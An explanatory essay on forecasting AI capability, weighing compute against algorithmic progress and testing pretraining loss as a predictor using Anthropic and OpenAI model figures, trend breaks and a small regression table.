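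Methods that work better at large scale make it even harder to separate gains from compute and gains from algorithms. In Davidson's example, a regression on public models would attribute part of the mixture-of-experts gain to compute, because that part appears as a steeper slope. A company that tested the method at 10²⁵ FLOP would call the whole fourfold gain algorithmic, and both descriptions would fit the same scores.

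The size of "algorithmic progress" depends heavily on what the term includes. The small model nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about 1/600 of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims any expertise in training models, roughly splits that saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better data. Algorithmic progress is therefore fivefold if it includes only learning algorithms, and a hundredfold if it also includes optimisations and data.

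McCandlish and Kaplan both describe overestimates of Anthropic's training compute. These add to the disagreement, because a regression that uses inflated figures for the newest models will attribute too much of their progress to scale. But Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can redo the analysis with correct ones. The user Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, also points out that "most" Claude models could exclude the largest, such as Mythos and Fable.

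For the period since early 2025, the evidence favours Kaplan's view, but it doesn't show that compute mattered little in earlier years, when developers had more room to scale up pretraining and did less reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much. A forecast based only on training compute would miss that acceleration.

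### Is pretraining loss a steadier target?

Loss has clear advantages as a forecast target. Pachocki argues that it summarises broad ability in a single number, and it doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But predicting what a model will be able to do requires converting loss into capability, and new training methods change that conversion.

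Anthropic's published figures allow a small test of the conversion. The predictions below come from a straight line fitted to the first four rows, which are the released models from 2026.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Predicted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | 171.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 173.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 176.3 |
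| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 180.2 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 | 179.6 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 | 184.2 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 | 188.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 | 152.8 |

For the three internal models, the line's out-of-sample R squared is 0.86 against the mean of the four released models and 0.65 against the best of them. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, all the models come from one company, and the line uses their actual losses. The August model also predates Fable 5.2, so this isn't a true back-test. The relation doesn't hold over a longer period. The line is 12 points too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same loss. Anthropic's later models get much more capability from a given loss than its earlier ones did, and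 the line can't account for that difference.

OpenAI's record shows that the trend in loss over time can break too. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to it, with a break in February 2026, and the slopes differ about sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for this difference as four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

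The acceleration looks much smaller at Anthropic. Its models' loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, up to the November internal model. The companies use different test data, so only the changes of pace are comparable, and only loosely.

The break in OpenAI's trend may have come from the company catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the earlier trend was unusually slow, and the later one may not last. The break could also be partly due to how the results were measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's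 models split text into tokens. He also notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, though he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

The capability indices have no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a note by METR researchers, which had less review than their usual reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer, and both Epoch AI's index and METR's let models use tokens flexibly. OpenAI's gains before 2026 may have come mostly from better use of tokens, and its later gains more from lower loss. Index scores could then rise at a steady pace even as the main source of the gains changed.

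That would make loss a poor substitute for a capability forecast in both periods. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast that loss would stay at its last value would have done well throughout, while the models' benchmark scores rose enormously. When loss then dropped quickly, a forecaster who converted loss into index points at the old rate would have predicted a sharp acceleration in the index, which didn't happen.

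Loss could become even less reliable if regulators or companies use it to set limits. Kaplan warns that developers could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost and without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. He also expects a cap on loss to push companies towards smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, which would change the relation between loss and capability again.
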